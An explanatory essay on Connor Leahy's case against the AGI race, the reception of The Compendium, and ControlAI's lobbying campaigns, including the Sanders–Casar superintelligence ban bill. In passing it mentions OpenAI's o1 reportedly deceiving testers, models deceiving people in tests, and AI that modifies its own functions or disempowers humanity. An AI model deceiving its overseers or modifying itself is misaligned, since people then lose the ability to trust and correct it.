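In the interview, Leahy sorted the people who want AGI into five overlapping groups. "Utopists" think they can use it to create a wonderful future, and he counts Anthropic and much of OpenAI among them. Big Tech companies want power and now pay for most of the race. Accelerationists think new technology is always good. A small group of "zealots" would welcome AI replacing humanity, and opportunists go wherever there is money. Leahy considers the utopists the biggest problem, because a good enough utopia can justify almost anything.

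Companies usually answer that if they stopped, someone worse would get there first, perhaps China. Leahy denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. He argues that if China races, everyone dies, and that America joining in would only make this happen slightly sooner.

That depends heavily on how likely disaster is. Suppose a government values a future under its own control at 100, one under its rival's control at 20 and extinction at 0. The rival is racing and, if it races alone, has a 50% chance of keeping its AGI under control. Staying out is then worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. If the government joins and each side is equally likely to win, a controlled outcome is worth 60 on average. Joining is the better choice as long as the chance of control stays above one in six, even though the rush makes extinction more likely. If the chance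 of control is zero whoever races, as Leahy thinks, joining gains nothing. He and the people he criticises may therefore disagree more about the fourth premise than about the incentives.

The Compendium also overstated its case against Anthropic, accusing it of breaking its word by releasing Claude after saying it didn't generally publish work that would speed up AI. A reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic explained that it had held back the first Claude and released it only once the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. The promise seems to have been about publishing methods, not releasing products.

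Leahy said that in Amodei's place he would stop building AGI, go to the president and ask for help in stopping everyone. In 2026 Amodei and others did part of this. In the statement that Clark reproduced, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This counts against any suggestion that company leaders would never ask for outside limits. But they asked for the means to control the pace, and did not promise to stop in the meantime.

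On 30 November 2026 Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company can evidently choose to slow down, but its delay gains very little time while rivals keep working, so the evidence on this point favours *The Compendium*.

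### Waiting for a warning

The last premise is aimed at policies that let developers continue until tests reveal a dangerous ability. The Compendium calls this approach reactive and says it reverses the usual burden of proof for risky industries, which have to show that a product is safe before they sell it.

A reader objected that the companies' own frameworks are not reactive in this sense. Anthropic, for example, defines levels of ability before any model reaches them and says which protections must be in place when one does. The objection is fair, since these rules apply without anyone having to be hurt first. But The Compendium is still right that the companies can amend their frameworks as they like, and that the frameworks contain no plan for governments to enforce them.

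The Compendium also predicts that people will dispute each threshold when a model reaches it. Its example is OpenAI's o1, whose reported deception critics had questioned. A reader complained that this misrepresented the critics, who had argued that the testers induced the deception and were measuring capabilities, not alignment. The authors agreed to reread the evidence and said they would probably reword the passage. If a test result can be this ambiguous, a rule that depends on one will be hard to enforce. Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample to the idea that nobody acts without a warning, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

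### How soon and how certain

In their summary, Leahy and colleagues write that AI poses "an extinction risk" and that they "suspect" there is too little time to solve alignment, but they give no date or probability. Leahy is blunter when speaking for himself. He told the Future of Life Institute that "AGI kills everybody" and that the deadline was "in the next couple of years". Two years later, AI had advanced a great deal, but the superintelligence he feared had not arrived. That is a reason for caution about his timing, though "a couple of years" is too loose a prediction for this to refute.

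Other people who worry about AI are mostly less certain. In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. When Conjecture surveyed its own staff in 2023, the median was above 50%. Neither result shows what most AI researchers believe, because both groups had chosen to work on AI safety, many presumably because they already thought the danger was serious. Conjecture's staff had also joined a company whose founders held strong views about it. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include lesser catastrophes.

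An estimate of 25% doesn't require much doubt about any single step. Someone might think there is a 63% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, a 63% chance that it is unaligned if it arrives, and a 63% chance that it takes control if it is unaligned, which multiply to 25%. A one-in-four chance of losing everything could justify drastic action, but it leaves more room than Leahy does for weighing a legally enforced halt against the benefits of AI and the difficulty of enforcement.

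## The turn to campaigning and how it was received

If superintelligence is as close and alignment as hard as Leahy thinks, research at one small company can't do much about either, but persuading people to stop the race might help. That could mean informing the public, lobbying legislators or winning a legally enforced moratorium. The first two can succeed without the third, since millions of people can watch a video and a hundred legislators can sign a statement without any company having to stop.

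### Open letters and an early quarrel

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which didn't require them to do anything. Nobody in charge at those companies had signed the March letter, as Conjecture's leaders complained in June.

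The complaint was part of a reply to anonymous critics who had posted a long assessment of Conjecture on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety. The critics thought all of Conjecture's public research amounted to less than a single workshop paper, and they advised people to work almost anywhere else in the field.

They also questioned Leahy's candour. Citing unnamed sources, they said Conjecture had stressed products to investors and safety to others, and had exaggerated its standing in the field to government. They had heard that its outreach was losing it goodwill among policymakers, and they feared that alarmism would make the risk less credible. They brought up Leahy's claim, as a student in 2019, to have replicated GPT-2. His model was weaker than the smallest official version, and he had publicly admitted the mistake.

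Conjecture called the post "a hit piece" and said most of it came from confidential talks with funders in August 2022. The critics answered that more than 90% came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, but thought that a dispute about strategy was turning into an attack on its reputation. It was already arguing, 16 months before *The Compendium*, that anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence.

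The critics' verdict on the research now looks too harsh. One reader said at the time that the sparse autoencoder work had already led several independent researchers to change direction, and its influence later grew. Outsiders can't check the accusations about candour, because the critics kept their sources confidential.

### The case for asking openly

Four months later, on 24 October 2023, Leahy and Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which accused other people of dishonesty. They wrote that they had often heard people argue in private that stopping AGI progress would be best but was politically impossible. According to this argument, anyone who asked for a stop would look extreme and lose influence over what was possible, so it was better to ask for less and keep quiet about the rest.

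They called this lying, regardless of intention, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also thought it was a bad strategy. When Leahy and Alfour told politicians that AGI development should stop, the politicians replied that most safety experts disagreed. Each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the AI companies' safety frameworks, known as responsible scaling policies. They believed many people praised these policies while privately wanting a halt. They singled out Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the idea, as "the loudest silence". They wanted funders and company staff to say publicly that a sane world would stop all AGI progress, and that without a stop there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die. People who agreed could then organise openly against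 the companies. Leahy and Alfour accepted that honest people would lose influence at first.

One reader objected that hiding a belief may mislead people but isn't what most of them mean by a lie. The reader added that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the essay's authors, expressed disappointment at the argument that lies of omission don't count. The reader is right that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. But if everyone who wants $20 mentions only $15, legislators will conclude that nobody serious wants $20, and this was the more important part of Leahy and Alfour's complaint.

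In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that people who hide their beliefs make honesty harder for others, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was "off". OliviaJ had once held much the same view as Conjecture, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. On GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, the essay has a score of only 14 but 74 comments.

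Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano expects humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". This is close to the candour Leahy and Alfour had asked for three years earlier, although it isn't a call to stop all AGI work. There is no sign that their essay prompted his statement.

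### From MAGIC to *A Narrow Path*

Also in October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Claire Dennis and Andrea Miotti, who worked on policy at Conjecture, proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build specialised systems. MAGIC would end the race to build AGI but would continue developing it, so it would still have to solve alignment, though without pressure from competitors.

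The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The 28 countries present and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They did not agree to any of the limits on development that campaigners wanted.

In *A Narrow Path* (October 2024), Miotti and colleagues proposed that countries first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would then build international institutions, including a joint laboratory, to keep the ban stable, and only after that develop powerful AI under human control.

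### *The Compendium* as persuasion

*The Compendium* came out at the end of the same month. While *A Narrow Path* was addressed to governments, *The Compendium* also asked ordinary readers to take civic action, talk about the risk and coordinate with others.

Some readers thought these requests were far too small for the danger described. One summed them up as "post on Twitter and talk to your friends", and wondered whether anyone should leave a prestigious technical job for that. One author replied that they had cut a final section on how civic action, communication and coordination would "add up to preventing extinction", because they couldn't make it clear enough before the deadline. They had written mainly for newcomers and invited people who already knew the field to contact them. The author thought a second version should suggest bigger projects. The missing section would have had to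 explain how conversations among friends could lead to a moratorium, which is the hardest step in the strategy.

Other complaints were about tone. One reader found the title grandiose. Another thought an uncharitable person could read the governance chapter as "a manifesto for world domination". The same reader doubted that better writing would help, saying most people had heard the argument and didn't find it convincing.

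The introduction opened with human evolution, which one reader feared would put off about 40% of Americans. Another replied that evolution is true and that writers should argue from true premises. A former creationist thought that removing the analogy would achieve little, because most religious conservatives deny that humans can go extinct, and suggested leaving that audience to other groups. The authors said that the prologue's confrontational tone was deliberate and that they were waiting to see whether it turned people away. They also resisted a suggestion to admit early how crazy the claim sounds, because hedging would make them seem less certain than they were.

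The reader who had wanted bigger projects still agreed with the basic strategy, arguing that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks had in recent years achieved far more through communication and policy work than through technical research. But people listened to Hinton and Bengio partly because of their decades of research, so their success doesn't show that less famous people should do the same. The reader also knew about ten junior or mid-career people who had left technical research to brief policymakers, and thought they were having more impact. ControlAI's campaign in Britain is better evidence, because it started with no contacts in Parliament.

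### ControlAI and its ties to Conjecture

ControlAI is legally separate from Conjecture, which was run for profit. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain, a common form for nonprofits, and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely.

The two organisations shared people, however. Miotti left Conjecture to lead ControlAI, and Shimi became a policy researcher there.

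Sources disagree about Leahy's original role at ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* (2026) lists him as a co-founder and adviser, and dates the founding to November 2023, but the entry rests on an automated check of a single source. ControlAI names only Miotti as founder and introduced Leahy on its podcast as an adviser while he was still running Conjecture, though he may also have been a co-founder.

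Less is public about ControlAI's funding. Its staff page lists no funders. The lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists donations as ControlAI's main source of income for February to December 2025. Neither record shows whether Conjecture or its founders contributed.

### Lobbying in Britain

ControlAI began contacting British lawmakers in December 2024. Its staff brief them one at a time and then ask for their public support. In March 2025 ControlAI launched this approach as the Direct Institutional Plan, which aims to reach every relevant person in a democracy, including officials and journalists.

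*More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-author give this breakdown in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. They disclose a conflict of interest because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

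The 125 lawmakers signed a statement that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they did not endorse a ban. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page displays their support below a headline about prohibiting superintelligence, which could easily suggest that they did. Leahy and Alfour attacked people who ask for less than they want, yet ControlAI's main British success came from a milder request. Unlike the people they criticised, though, ControlAI openly says that it wants a ban.

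The signatures are probably the campaign's clearest effect. Of the lawmakers who met ControlAI's staff and did not already support the cause, about 48.5% went on to sign. The web page partly credits "thousands of messages from people like you", but lgonza and the co-author estimate that emails from the public directly produced only about 5 to 10 signatures. Roughly three full-time advisers did most of the work.

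The pair rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. They compare it with Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign that won the support of 192 members of the House of Commons (MPs) and 54 members of the House of Lords in about five and a half years. ControlAI's total grew about twice as fast, but it includes devolved legislators, and only about half of its 93 Westminster supporters are MPs. Both campaigns gained about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. However, ControlAI's cause was much less familiar, and it started without the political connections behind the People's Pledge.

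ControlAI's effect on Parliament's business is harder to measure. The House of Lords held debates on AI risks and superintelligence in January 2026. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the group "sparked" two debates. lgonza and their co-author write in one place that ControlAI spearheaded them and in another only that they "followed". ControlAI had briefed many peers, so it may well have helped bring the debates about, but AI was also becoming a bigger political issue.

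The evidence is better for ControlAI's part in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and MPs from several parties proposed it on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report that considered superintelligence as a national security threat. The Commons had not considered it by early May. Even if it passed, companies could go on developing superintelligence until an emergency occurred.

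ControlAI has had much less access to the people who run the government. It has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but lgonza and their co-author count only about one documented ministerial meeting for it between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters. They acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided because ControlAI mostly approached ordinary legislators.

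### Canada, the United States and the Sanders–Casar bill

Leahy has testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti lists Leahy, himself and researchers from other organisations as witnesses, and writes that ControlAI's work "led to" the hearings. One ControlAI employee had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, which makes some influence plausible. By August 2026, more than 30 of them supported its campaign, and ControlAI had briefed over 400 lawmakers in Canada, Britain, Germany and the United States.

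ControlAI's US branch, directed by Leahy, asks directly for a global ban. ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and more than 195,000 messages from the public to elected officials. Most of the briefings were for staff, since ControlAI had met only 18 members of Congress by May. It refuses to back moratoriums on building data centres, because they would not deal with the risk of extinction.

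On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill much closer to what ControlAI wants. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because AI that only matches humans would count, the ban would cover AGI as well as what most people mean by superintelligence.

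The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The government would have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would prohibit systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or modifying their own functions. Existing models can already deceive people in tests, so companies would probably dispute how broadly this rule applied.

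Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

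ControlAI's part in the bill is unclear. It says it has written draft legislation for the United States, but not that it wrote this bill, and the official summary, Roll Call and Fortune do not mention it. Its staff had spent over a year urging Congress to pass such a ban. On the day of the announcement, Miotti (2026) argued in Time, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, that governments should act without waiting for "another warning shot".

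Sanders had other sources of advice and other reasons to act. Earlier in the year he had made a popular video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, another nonprofit. In September researchers at AI companies were publicly warning of extinction, and several of the companies' leaders were asking for more oversight. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that month on bills in Britain and the United States. ControlAI may have made legislators more willing to listen, but the bill might well have appeared without it.

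### Paid videos and the money behind them

ControlAI pays popular video makers to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. These figures don't measure how many viewers were convinced. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he takes the different views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

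Opponents accuse the wider movement of paying to make the public afraid of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, which Fortune (2025) described as an alleged $1 billion plot. Donors have spent heavily on AI safety, and ControlAI pays for some of its publicity. But research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Any effort to make extinction the public's main fear had therefore not succeeded by April 2026.

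The Inquirer also reports criticism from people who want AI regulated. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said the money behind the rival camps had polarised the debate and drawn attention away from civil rights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was more worried that many safety advocates were "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would really hurt them. Leahy and Alfour had made a similar complaint in 2023.
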